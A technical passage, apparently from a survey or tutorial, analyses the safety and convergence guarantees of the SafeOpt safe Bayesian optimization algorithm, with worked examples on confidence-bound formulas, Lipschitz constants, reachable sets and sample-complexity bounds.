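B + R √( ln det(Kₜ + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ) ), with λ̄ = max(1, λ),

and describes it as valid for any λ above zero. The 2024 version has R/√λ in place of R and rescales the kernel matrix accordingly. The two formulas agree at λ = 1, and above 1 the older one is merely more cautious, but below 1 it is too small. To see this, let f be zero everywhere, with B = 0, normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. After one measurement at a setting with k(x, x) = 1, the older formula gives an interval of ±0.026 around the prediction. The prediction is almost equal to the noise, so the interval contains the true value only about 20% of the time instead of at least 95%. A user with λ below 1 should take the 2024 version.

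### Comparing widths on the dial

The dial example shows how these formulas affect a search. Suppose that the noise never exceeds 0.1, B is 2 and δ is 0.05, and that the algorithm has measured positions 0 and 0.3 once each. The table uses the correct γ for each λ and assumes a planned run of 100 steps for Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula (labeled "sub-Gaussian"). The last column gives the number of readings at position 0 needed to certify position 0.1 under the Lipschitz rule, with L = 2 and a threshold of 0. It assumes that the algorithm starts with no earlier measurements and that every reading is 1.0.

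| Formula | λ | √β | Half-width at 0.3 (tested) | Half-width at 0.9 (untested) | Readings to certify 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | 0.01 | 363 | 35.8 | 289 | more than 100,000 |
| Sub-Gaussian | 1.02 | 2.31 | 1.46 | 2.17 | 11 |
| Determinant | 0.01 | 5.75 | 0.57 | 4.58 | 1 |
| Constant 2, no guarantee | 0.01 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 1 |

The bounded-noise formula is useless here because its interval of ±35.8 is far wider than the range the norm bound already gives. Since |f(x)| is at most B √k(x, x), a function with a norm of at most 2 stays between −2 and 2 on the dial. SafeOpt would remain safe with the wider interval, but it would hardly ever leave the seed set. Fiedler and colleagues likewise warn that overly cautious bounds can prevent exploration completely.

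The determinant formula has a larger factor than the sub-Gaussian one, yet its interval at the tested position is less than half as wide. Away from the data its interval is the wider one, because a small λ comes with a large factor and σ has barely shrunk there. The intervals at the tested positions matter most for safety on the dial, since the Lipschitz rule starts from their lower ends. The user can also cut every interval to the range from −2 to 2 without weakening the guarantee, which removes most of the excess width at position 0.9.

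λ is therefore a parameter to choose, and it need not match the actual noise variance. Whitehouse and colleagues improve the theory of GP-UCB by adjusting λ to the smoothness of the kernel, whereas earlier analyses treated it as a small constant.

Fiedler and colleagues report that intervals from computable bounds of this kind are often not much wider than those from the usual rules of thumb. On the dial they are nearly three times as wide as with √β = 2, so the extra width depends on the problem. Before such bounds came into use, implementations turned to fixed values. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests that the large constants of the first bound and the difficulty of evaluating the second may explain why.

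### What each constant costs

The next table starts from the earlier example, with t = 10, δ = 0.05, γ = 3, B = 2 and R = 0.1, and changes one number at a time. The last column uses the determinant formula with γ in place of the actual information gain and λ = R². The value of γ is only illustrative. Because the columns use different λ, only the changes within a column are comparable.

| Change | Bounded noise | Sub-Gaussian | Determinant, with γ |
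|---|---|---|---|
| None | 366 | 2.37 | 5.46 |
| δ = 0.000001 | 1,941 | 2.60 | 7.80 |
| γ = 30 | 1,157 | 2.82 | 10.12 |
| B = 20 | 367 | 20.37 | 23.46 |

In the two later formulas, cutting the allowed risk δ from one in 20 to one in a million makes the intervals only 10% wider in one case and 43% wider in the other, because δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With these formulas, a user who trusts the other assumptions has little reason to accept a δ of 5% for an expensive robot. In the bounded-noise formula, the same change makes the intervals more than five times as wide.

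The information gain γ is under the square root but not inside a logarithm, so it increases the factor more than δ does as the run goes on. How much more depends on R/√λ, which multiplies the root. If λ = R², this multiplier is 1 and a tenfold increase in γ nearly doubles the factor. If λ is close to 1 and there is little noise, the same increase raises the factor by less than a fifth, but each reading then updates the GP less.

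In both later formulas, B widens the intervals more than any other constant because it enters directly. A cautious user who is unsure of the norm and sets B to 20 instead of 2 makes the intervals four to nine times as wide. More data shrink the σ that B multiplies, but they do not reduce B itself. B hardly matters in the first formula because the noise term there is so large.

### Bounds from 2025

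Two more recent papers change the noise term. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits (2025)* proves a self-normalized Bernstein-type inequality, which takes the variance of the noise into account. This can help if the noise is usually small and only occasionally large, since a worst-case bound treats every reading as equally noisy. The proof extends Freedman's inequality, which Srinivas and colleagues used, so that the limit on the accumulated variance can depend on the run so far. The new inequality does not depend explicitly on the dimension, so it also suits kernels with infinitely many features.

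*Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity (2025)* develops bounds for noise that is not sub-Gaussian and applies them to GP-UCB. A SafeOpt user could apply such a bound in the same way, provided that it holds at all steps and the noise meets its assumptions. In the GP-UCB version, √β is still the norm bound B plus a noise term, as in the older formulas. Better knowledge of the noise can therefore reduce the noise term, but √β still cannot fall below B.

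## Which optimum does the algorithm promise to find?

The benchmark in Theorem 1, f*_ε, can be far below the best value in D. It depends on the seeds, L, ε and how finely the user has divided the range of settings. A small change in any of these can halve it.

### Certifying one step at a time

Suppose an algorithm has certified a set S and knows f there to within ε, so that the lower end of each interval lies at most ε below the true value. The Lipschitz rule then certifies at least the settings in

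R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x′ in D : f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S }.

Sui and colleagues call R_ε the one-step reachability operator. Each setting x in S adds everything within a distance of (f(x) − ε − h)/L. The algorithm can then measure the new settings and certify others from them, which corresponds to applying R_ε again. On a finite D the set eventually stops growing, and the final set is the closure R̄_ε(S₀). The benchmark is the largest value in it:

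f*_ε = max { f(x) : x in R̄_ε(S₀) }.

The definitions of R̄_ε(S₀) and f*_ε use the true function f, which is unknown in a real search, so a user cannot compute either one. They are used only to state and prove the guarantee.

Berkenkamp and colleagues extend the operator to several safety constraints. A new setting must then pass the rule for every constraint, but a different certified setting may certify it for each one. The objective determines which reachable setting is best but does not affect which settings are reachable.

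### Why the search covers the reachable set

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that if every interval contains f and part of R̄_ε(S₀) still lies outside the safe set, R_ε would add at least one setting x′ to the current safe set. Some certified x therefore satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper end of the interval at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander.

The algorithm always tests the point with the widest confidence interval among the expanders and maximizers. If the safe set does not grow, all of these intervals eventually shrink to a width of at most ε. The lower end of the interval at x is then at least f(x) − ε, so x′ passes the Lipschitz rule and joins the safe set. The safe set therefore keeps growing until it contains all of R̄_ε(S₀).

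A similar argument shows that the recommended setting's true value is at most ε below that of the best certified setting once the maximizers' intervals are narrow enough. The best certified setting is always one of the maximizers, so the lower end of its interval is then at most ε below its true value. SafeOpt recommends the setting whose interval has the highest lower end, and that setting's true value is at least as high as its lower end.

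A larger ε shrinks the region in which the algorithm has to find the optimum and lets the algorithm fall further short of that optimum. The proof does not require the same number for both effects. A user could wait until the expanders' intervals are no wider than ε₁, the maximizers' intervals are no wider than ε₂, and no further setting passes the Lipschitz rule. The recommended setting would then have a value of at least f*_ε₁ − ε₂.

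The safe set also has an upper limit. If the intervals are correct, the Lipschitz rule never certifies a point outside R̄₀(S₀), the set reachable with exact knowledge of f. The final safe set therefore lies between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀). In their 2015 experiments, Sui and colleagues measured progress against R̄₀(S₀), the larger set.

### A dip on the way to the optimum

Take 14 settings on a line, 0.1 apart, with a threshold of 0 and L = 1. The seed is position 0.

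| Position | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | … | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | … | 1.05 |

From position 0.5 onward the value rises by 0.1 per step. Every setting on the line is safe, and the best one is at the far end. The next table shows the farthest position in the set after each application of R_ε.

| Applications of R_ε | ε = 0.05, L = 1 | ε = 0.06, L = 1 | ε = 0.05, L = 2 |
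|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Benchmark f*_ε | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The outcome depends on the step from position 0.4 to position 0.5. The value at 0.4 is 0.15, and with L = 1 the function could fall by as much as 0.1 by the next position, which leaves 0.05 for the error ε. The step just succeeds with ε = 0.05, and rising values then make each later step easier. If ε is 0.06, the step fails, and no other certified position allows a step to 0.5 or beyond.

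The guaranteed value is f*_ε − ε, so it drops from 1.00 to 0.44 when ε rises by only 0.01. At the smaller ε, only position 1.3 satisfies the guarantee, but at the larger ε an algorithm could satisfy it by recommending the seed it started from.

A search that has narrowed its intervals only to 0.06 may still have crossed the dip, because the lower ends of some intervals may be less than 0.06 below the true values. Neither the search nor the event that all intervals are correct depends on ε, so the theorem covers every ε at once. If the user continues the same run until the guarantee for ε = 0.05 applies, the benchmark improves to 1.05.

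The user can see that stopping at 0.06 might be too early, because position 0.4 remains an expander as long as position 0.5 is uncertified. The upper end of its interval is at least 0.15. If no expanders remain and the intervals are correct, the safe set equals R̄₀(S₀), and more tests under the same L cannot enlarge it.

L also limits how much the user might be missing. Once the interval at position 0.4 is no wider than 0.06, its upper end is at most 0.21. Position 1.3 is 0.9 away, so its value can be at most 1.11. This bound is more than twice the value of the seed, which may be a good reason to continue.

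### How the grid and the seed change the benchmark

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that learning the constraint to accuracy ε is equivalent to requiring a minimum slack of ε, meaning that f must stay at least ε above the threshold. On the line, a slack of ε is not quite enough. The lowest value is 0.15 above the threshold, yet the search fails with an accuracy of 0.06. To move from one position to the next, the search needs enough slack to cover both the error and the largest possible drop in f over the distance between them.

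A finer grid reduces that drop. If the user adds a setting halfway between each pair of neighbors, with a value halfway between theirs, the possible drop per step is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The search can then cross the dip with ε = 0.06, and also with ε = 0.05 and L = 2. With a spacing of 0.2, the search cannot get past position 0.4, even if f is known exactly there. However, a finer grid also puts more settings into the reachable set, which raises the number of tests in the theorem.

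On a very fine grid, the reachable set is essentially the connected region around the seed where f stays above h + ε. Any valid L then gives the same region, though a larger L requires more, shorter steps. Theorem 1 assumes a finite D, so in a real search the points always have some spacing, and the value of L can affect the reachable set.

A seed with a lower value can be a better starting point than one with a higher value. With ε = 0.06, a seed at position 0.5 has a value of 0.25, half that of the original seed, but it lies beyond the difficult step and gives a benchmark of 1.05. Adding safe seeds never lowers the benchmark, because a larger starting set has a reachable set at least as large. An engineer with several known safe controllers should therefore include all of them, even poor ones.

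### Safe regions that the search cannot reach

If the dip on the line went below the threshold, the Lipschitz rule could not get the search across it with any accuracy, grid or valid L. From a setting x, the rule certifies every setting within a certain distance. If it certified a position on the far side of the dip, it would also certify the unsafe positions in between, which cannot happen when L is valid and the intervals are correct.

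*BOATS* (2024), on active control of thermoacoustic systems, demonstrates this by minimizing a function whose safe settings form two separate regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The global minimum is at 14. Starting from seeds in the first region, SafeOpt safely found the best setting there but did not reach the second region. It could have found the global minimum if the seed set had included points near it.

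With two or more parameters, the search may be able to go around an unsafe region. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) gives the example of a U-shaped safe region, where SafeOpt can follow the bend from one arm to the other. The paper's own method runs SafeOpt along one straight line at a time and can fail on such a region. According to the paper, the most one can hope to explore is the connected part of the safe region that contains the seed.

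Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions also arise in practice, when engineers tune the parameters of linear control systems. A user cannot tell from the convergence of a SafeOpt run whether a better safe region exists elsewhere.

### When L is wrong

If L is too high, the guarantee still holds, because a function that never changes faster than 1 also never changes faster than 2. But the benchmark is lower. On the line, for L of at least 1, the search can cross the dip only if ε is at most 0.15 − 0.1 · L. With L = 1.2, the user needs an accuracy of 0.03 instead of 0.05, which makes the 1/ε² term in Theorem 1 nearly three times as large. With L = 2, the search cannot get past position 0.4 even with exact knowledge of f, so the guarantee covers only values near the seed's.

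An L that is too low undermines the safety guarantee. If the function in the example instead kept falling at a slope of 1 all the way, and the user set L to 0.5, knowing the seed's value of 0.5 exactly would be enough for the rule to certify every position up to 1.0. But positions 0.6 to 1.0 would all be unsafe, and the value at 1.0 would be −0.5. SafeOpt might well test one of these positions soon, because their intervals would be wide.

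A smaller δ would not help, because the only interval used in this example was already correct and the error came from the step between two settings.

How bad the violation can be depends on how far L is off. Let L* be the smallest valid constant. If the intervals are correct, a setting certified from x has a value of at least

h − (L*/L − 1) · (f(x) − h).

If L is 10% too low, the shortfall is at most about 11% of the margin at x. If L is half of L*, the shortfall can be as large as the whole margin, as in the example. These errors do not accumulate, because an unsafe setting has a correct lower end below h and so cannot certify any other setting.

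A low L does not always cause a violation. Every setting on the original line is safe, so a user with L = 0.5 would cross the dip more easily and never test anything unsafe. A successful run therefore does not prove that L was high enough.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested a similar passage with several values of L. Starting from 0, the search had to cross a stretch up to 2.3 where the function came very close to the threshold, while a lower peak at −2.5 was easier to reach. SafeOpt took longer to cross this stretch when L was too low or too high. The experiment does not test how a low L affects safety under the Lipschitz rule, because their version of SafeOpt certified settings from the GP's own lower bound and used L only to identify expanders.

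For their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the gradients of several random functions drawn from the GP. This shows how steep such functions typically are but does not rule out a steeper one. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can relate L to a familiar property, the system's sensitivity to changes in its settings.

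Another option is to derive the limit from the RKHS norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses the inequality

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))),

which holds for kernels such as the squared exponential, where k(x, x) is the same at every setting. The right-hand side replaces L · d(x, x′) in the safe set, the expanders and the reachability operator, and the paper's optimality theorem uses the resulting benchmark. The user then needs no separate L but must know the norm. On the dial from the earlier sections, a norm of 2 allows a drop of 0.40 between neighboring positions, twice as much as L = 2 does. The reachable set can therefore be smaller than with a well-chosen L.

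### Is this benchmark the best possible?

Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm that can learn f only to within ε could certify a setting outside R̄_ε(S₀) as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues call this set the best one can do without violating the constraints.

The claim is correct if the algorithm knows nothing about f beyond L and the values on the reachable set to within ε. Take any x′ outside the set. One can construct another function that equals f − ε on the reachable set and then falls away from it as fast as L allows:

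g(y) = max { f(x) − ε − L · d(x, y) : x in R̄_ε(S₀) }.

The function g never changes faster than L, and measurements with an error of up to ε cannot rule it out. It is below h at x′, because otherwise R_ε would have added x′. An algorithm that certified x′ as safe would be wrong if g were the true function.

But Theorem 1 also assumes a bound on the RKHS norm, and the function g may violate it. In the dial example, with a threshold of 0, L = 2 and B = 2, suppose that positions 0 and 0.1 both have a value of exactly 0.15. The Lipschitz rule allows a value as low as −0.05 at position 0.2, so the reachable set ends at position 0.1. Yet any function with values of 0.15, 0.15 and 0 at these three positions has a norm of at least 2.63, and one that falls below 0 at position 0.2 needs an even larger norm. Anyone who trusts B = 2 can therefore certify position 0.2 as safe. This remains true if the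 two known values are off by up to 0.01, because the smallest possible norm is then still 2.11.

The norm bound helps here because a function that has equal values at two neighboring positions and then drops suddenly at the third is unlikely to satisfy it. The Lipschitz rule uses only one certified setting at a time, so it cannot take this pattern into account. The inequality from *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses the norm but compares only two settings at a time, so it also fails to certify position 0.2.

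In other cases the Lipschitz rule certifies more settings. If the value at position 0 is exactly 1 and nothing else is known, L = 2 guarantees a value of at least 0.4 at position 0.3. A function with a norm of 1.82 can fall from 1 to 0 over that distance, so a norm bound of 2 does not rule out an unsafe value there. An algorithm that used both assumptions could certify every setting that either one certifies, and possibly more.

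For very smooth kernels, a safe search could in theory certify far more than the benchmark includes. Functions in the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel are so smooth that knowing one exactly on any short interval determines it everywhere, even beyond an unsafe region. In practice, small measurement errors grow too quickly with distance for anyone to certify a remote region this way. But the theoretical possibility shows that R̄_ε(S₀) is a limit of the Lipschitz rule, not of safe search in general.

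In their 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues describe a variant that can get past this limit because it also certifies a setting as safe if the GP's own lower bound there meets the threshold. In the theorem for this variant, the number of settings in D replaces |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, which fits, since its safe set can extend beyond R̄₀(S₀). The bound on the number of tests is therefore larger, but Sui and colleagues expect the variant to perform better in some applications.

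The claim also assumes that the algorithm learns about a setting only from completed tests. Baumann and colleagues drop this assumption for robots, whose state an engineer can monitor during a trial. If the robot approaches the edge of the states from which recovery is known to be possible, their algorithm switches to a backup controller that has proved safe from there. The algorithm can therefore try a controller it has not certified, and so discover a safe region that is not connected to the seed.

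## How many evaluations does the convergence guarantee require?

Theorem 1 guarantees a near-optimal recommendation after t* tests. For a modest problem with 100 reachable settings, t* is about 700,000, while the first quadrotor experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues used 30 flights. Much of this gap comes from how the proof counts tests.

### From information to interval width

The proof assumes that every interval contains f. It uses the facts that testing a setting with a wide interval yields a lot of information and that the total information is limited.

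Let wⱼ be the width of the interval at the setting xⱼ that the algorithm picks for test j. This interval is never wider than the latest GP interval, so

wⱼ² ≤ 4 βⱼ σ²ⱼ₋₁(xⱼ).

The information from n tests is a sum with one term per test:

I = ½ Σⱼ ln(1 + σ⁻² σ²ⱼ₋₁(xⱼ)).

If the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1, the model's variance s before a test lies between 0 and 1. For such s,

s ≤ ln(1 + σ⁻² s) / ln(1 + σ⁻²),

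because the logarithm is concave and the two sides agree at 0 and at 1. Adding up over all tests gives

Σⱼ wⱼ² ≤ 4βₙ Σⱼ σ²ⱼ₋₁(xⱼ) ≤ 8βₙ I / ln(1 + σ⁻²) ≤ C₁ βₙ γₙ.

The constant C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²) in the theorem comes from this step. At least one copy of Berkenkamp and colleagues' proof has √β instead of β in this sum, but the lemma that follows from it has the correct β.

### From interval width to the number of tests

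Sui and colleagues divide a run into stages during which the safe set does not change. Within a stage, the upper end of each confidence interval can only fall and the lower end can only rise. A setting that is neither an expander nor a maximizer therefore cannot become one until the next stage, so the set of candidates Gₜ ∪ Mₜ cannot grow. The widest interval among the candidates cannot get wider either.

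Suppose a stage began after test n₀. The latest width wₙ is then the smallest of the last n − n₀ widths, so (n − n₀) wₙ² is at most the sum of their squares. This gives

wₙ ≤ √(C₁ βₙ γₙ / (n − n₀)).

The widest candidate interval is therefore no wider than ε once the stage has lasted C₁βγ/ε² tests.

At that point, as the previous section explained, either the Lipschitz rule certifies another setting or the safe set already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀). In the first case, a new stage begins. In the second, the recommended setting is within ε of the benchmark and stays there because the highest lower end in the safe set never falls.

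The safe set never leaves R̄₀(S₀), so it can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times. Adding the final stage, in which it does not grow, gives at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 stages. Multiplying this by the length of a stage gives the condition in Theorem 1:

t* ≥ C₁ β γ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

### A worked example

Take noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an accuracy ε of 0.1 and 100 reachable settings. Let √β stay at 2 and γ at 10. Then C₁ = 8 / ln 101 = 1.73, and one stage can last

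1.73 × 4 × 10 / 0.01 ≈ 6,900 tests.

With 101 stages, this comes to about 700,000 tests. At one test per minute, the run would take 16 months.

Even this figure is too low, because γ grows with the number of tests. Testing a single setting 700,000 times already gives an information gain of 9.0, which leaves only 1.0 for the other 99 settings combined if γ is 10. A fixed √β of 2 is also too small for the theorem.

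The quadrotor experiment shows that the bound can be uninformative for a short run. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to twice that of the function values under the GP model. If the function values are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the noise variance is 4 and C₁ is 35.9. Their lengthscale was so short relative to the search range that 30 flights could be nearly independent, which makes γ about 3.3. With √β = 2, the bound on the width of the confidence interval after 30 flights is 4.0, the same as the width before the first flight.

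### Why the bound is so loose

The proof allows each stage to use the whole limit C₁βγ, although that limit applies to the sum over the entire run. Counting the limit only once gives a much smaller number of evaluations.

This can be done by changing the algorithm slightly so that, before each test, it repeats the Lipschitz rule until no further setting passes. The change takes computing time but no extra tests, and the safety argument stays the same. The run has converged once all candidate intervals are no wider than ε. If part of R̄_ε(S₀) were still missing from the safe set at that point, some expander would have a lower end high enough to certify a new setting, but the algorithm has already added every such setting. Fewer than C₁βγ/ε² tests can have a width above ε, because otherwise their squared widths would add up to more than C₁βγ. In the example, about 6,900 tests are enough, instead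 of 700,000. The original algorithm, which applies the rule once per round, needs at most 100 more, one for each setting it might still have to add.

For a small grid, an even simpler calculation gives a tighter upper bound. After n tests of the same setting, its variance under the model is at most σ²/n, regardless of any tests of other settings. Its interval is therefore no wider than ε after 4βσ²/ε² tests, which is 16 in the example. With 100 reachable settings, the run converges after at most 1,600 tests. This is more than 400 times fewer than the published condition requires, even though the calculation ignores what tests of one setting reveal about another.

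The next table compares the three counts, first with the fixed values and then with larger ones. The last two rows use the largest γ possible for 100 settings, which the section on grids below explains. The last row also uses the determinant formula for √β with B = 2, δ = 0.05 and the noise variance as λ.

| Values of γ and √β | Published condition | Limit counted once | Count per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
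| γ = 10, √β = 2 | 700,000 | 6,900 | 1,600 |
| Largest γ, √β = 2 | 63 million | 450,000 | 1,600 |
| Largest γ, √β from the formula | 58 billion | 370 million | 590,000 |

The count per setting is the smallest in every row, but it grows in proportion to the number of reachable settings. With γ = 10 and √β = 2, the information limit is smaller once there are more than about 430 reachable settings.

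Part of the remaining looseness comes from the inequality that bounds the model's variance in terms of information. The inequality is exact for a setting where the variance is still at its initial value. But if the variance has already fallen to 0.01, the inequality gives a bound of 0.15, which is 15 times too high. Most tests in a long run are at settings where the variance is already low.

### How fast the information gain grows

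The published condition depends on γ, which depends on the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a computer can approximate γ to within a small constant factor for any given kernel. But working out how t* behaves for small ε requires knowing how fast γ grows.

The sharpest rates come from Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*. For settings in a d-dimensional cube and a fixed noise variance, they prove that γₜ grows in proportion to

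- (ln t)^(d+1) / (ln ln t)^d for the squared exponential kernel
- t^(d/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν.

In the Matérn family of kernels, a larger ν means smoother functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues used ν = 3/2 for the quadrotor, which allows less smooth functions than the squared exponential kernel does. Both rates are sharp up to constant factors, so a better analysis of γ cannot lower them.

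The Matérn rate comes from balancing the information in a function's values on a grid against the information left once those values are known. A grid with M steps in each direction over the cube has about Mᵈ points, which account for about Mᵈ independent pieces of information. If a function with a norm of at most 1 is zero at all of these points, its values elsewhere are at most of order M^(−ν). The variance left at each setting once the grid values are known is therefore of order M^(−2ν), so t tests can add at most about t · M^(−2ν) more information. The two amounts are equal when M is t^(1/(2ν+d)), which gives the rate above. Each additional parameter makes γ grow faster because the number of grid points grows quickly with d.

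In 2009, Srinivas and colleagues gave a less favorable exponent for the Matérn kernel, d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). A 2021 result by Vakili and colleagues had essentially the current exponent but assumed a property of the kernel that, as far as Janz and colleagues know, nobody has verified for either kernel. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) cites the new Matérn rate as holding for every ν > 0. The paper also covers noise whose variance changes from test to test. The information gain is then at most what it would be if every test had the smallest variance, so a user can put that variance into the formulas.

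### When the bound is empty

The scaling factor √β in the valid formulas grows roughly like √γ, so β grows like γ and the product βγ like γ². The condition in Theorem 1 then has the form

t ≥ K γₜ² / ε²,

where K depends on the noise and the number of reachable settings. If γ grows more slowly than √t, the left side eventually overtakes the right side for every ε. If γ grows faster than √t, the right side pulls ahead as t increases, and for a small ε no number of tests satisfies the condition. The theorem then gives no finite t*, although its safety guarantee still holds.

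For the Matérn kernel, the exponent d/(2ν+d) is below ½ only if d < 2ν. The table shows the consequences for a fixed number of reachable settings.

| Kernel | Parameters d | Growth of γ | Halving ε multiplies t* by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | any | power of ln t | 4, plus a logarithmic increase |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 1 | t^0.17 | 8 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 2 | t^0.29 | 25 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 3 | t^0.38 | 256 |
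| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 4 | t^0.44 | 260,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1 | t^0.25 | 16 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 2 | t^0.40 | 1,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 3 | t^0.50 | no finite t* for small ε |

Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side of the original condition, but t* more than quadruples because β and γ also grow with the length of the run.

The quadrotor experiment tuned a linear controller with two parameters, using a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. With the exponent from 2009, γ could have grown like t^0.67, and the bound would not have given a finite number of evaluations. With the new exponent of 0.40, the bound is finite, but halving ε still makes it about 1,000 times larger.

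*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with exploring a system with unknown dynamics, has a similar restriction. It assumes a kernel whose information gain grows slowly enough to keep the amount of exploration finite.

The bound can also be empty if √β grows too fast. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* has a theorem of the same form as the 2015 theorem, where √β includes the combined size of all the noise bounds so far. The paper notes that it has no general proof that t* is finite. For one experiment with a simulated robot arm, it infers that t* is finite from a plot in which √β grows no faster than √t over 200 tests.

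That growth is too fast for the theorem, because if √β grows like √t, then β grows like t and βγ grows faster than t. In the robot arm experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the paper sets the GP's noise variance to 0.01. Each test adds a noise bound that is almost certainly at least 0.01, so √β is at least about 0.1 · √t. After t tests, the model's standard deviation at any setting is at least about 0.1/√t. The growth in √β cancels the decrease in the standard deviation, so the GP interval never becomes narrower than about 0.02, while the target accuracy is 0.001. No t satisfies the theorem's condition for these numbers. The experiment had no safety violations and found better settings over its 200 tests, but the optimality theorem does not explain that result.

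### What a finite grid changes

Theorem 1 assumes a finite set D, and on such a set γ cannot keep growing like a power of t. Sui and colleagues give the bound

γₜ ≤ |D| ln(1 + σ⁻² t |D| max k(x, x)).

For a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, Hadamard's inequality for determinants gives a tighter version:

γₜ ≤ (|D| / 2) ln(1 + t / (|D| σ²)).

This value is exact if the kernel treats all settings as independent and t is a multiple of |D|. It is also the largest γ used in the table of counts above. Because it grows only like ln t, t* is finite on any fixed grid, even for a rough kernel with many parameters, as long as √β is valid and depends on γ in the usual way.

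The bound is finite but offers little reassurance, because it grows with the size of the grid. If the kernel's rate is too high, t* increases without limit as the user refines the grid.

A finer grid increases t* even when γ stays the same. In two dimensions, halving the spacing turns 2,500 settings into about 10,000. With the noise, accuracy, √β and γ of the worked example, the published condition rises from 17 million to 69 million tests if all settings are reachable. If the information limit counts only once and the algorithm repeats the Lipschitz rule before each test, the number stays at 6,900 because it no longer depends on the grid size. Real searches are probably closer to this second case, since neighboring settings on a fine grid have almost the same value and one test narrows the intervals of all of them.

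So a user who refines the grid to cross a dip, as in the previous section, will probably need far fewer extra tests than the published bound implies.

### How much better could any algorithm do?

Lower bounds show how many tests are unavoidable. Ordinary GP optimization, which has no safety constraints, is a special case of the safe problem in which the threshold is so low that every setting is safe and the seed set contains all of D. Any lower bound for ordinary GP optimization therefore also applies to an algorithm that has to handle every safe problem.

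Ma and Scarlett (2026) prove the most general such bound in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*. It applies to the cumulative regret, which is the sum over all T tests of the gap between the best value and the tested value. For normal noise and every non-constant continuous kernel, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(Tγ_T / ln T). Earlier lower bounds covered only particular kernels.

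In their proof, Ma and Scarlett construct a family of functions with small peaks in different places. The peaks have height (σ/4)√(d/T), where d is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent features of f that T tests can detect above the noise. After T noisy tests, an algorithm can hardly tell one of these functions from a function that is zero everywhere, so it cannot reliably find the peak.

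The same argument applies to a single recommendation after T tests. If d is at least 4, its expected shortfall is at least (σ/16)√(d/T) for some function in the family. To bring this down to ε, an algorithm needs

T ≥ σ² d / (256 ε²).

For the worked example this is less than one test, so the constant is far too small to be useful in practice, but the growth rate is more informative. Up to logarithmic factors, d grows like γ, so the unavoidable number of tests grows like γ/ε². SafeOpt's published condition grows like γ² |R̄₀(S₀)| / ε², which is larger by a factor of about γ |R̄₀(S₀)|. Counting the information limit once removes |R̄₀(S₀)|, the number of reachable settings, from this gap and leaves a factor of about γ.

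For ordinary optimization, several algorithms come close to the lower bound. Ma and Scarlett list some that choose tests by experimental design, shrink the search range in steps or eliminate settings in batches. They also show that upper and lower bounds match to within a constant factor for some kernels, including the Matérn kernel with ν below 2. But these methods may test any setting, including unsafe ones, so their rates do not show that a safe algorithm could be as fast.

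SafeOpt's extra factor of γ comes from √β. Janz and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that, when an algorithm picks its settings one after another, the width of confidence intervals must in general depend on the information gain. A sharper confidence bound alone is therefore unlikely to remove the factor for every kernel. To remove it, an algorithm would probably have to choose its tests differently.

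*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound for exploring unknown dynamics under an explicit safety requirement. Its proof, too, reduces the problem to ordinary GP optimization. Such a reduction cannot measure how many additional evaluations safety requires, such as the tests an algorithm must run in a narrow passage before it may move on.

### Checking convergence during a run

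Sui and colleagues propose stopping once the confidence interval at every expander and maximizer is at most ε wide. This check doesn't require knowing γ or the size of the reachable set. It relies on the same event as the safety guarantee, so it adds nothing to the failure probability δ.

In rare cases, the check can succeed one round too early. The algorithm may have just certified a setting whose interval is already narrow because of nearby tests, and it could use that setting to certify others in the next round, before any new test. Repeating the Lipschitz rule until no further setting passes, and only then comparing the widths with ε, avoids this problem.

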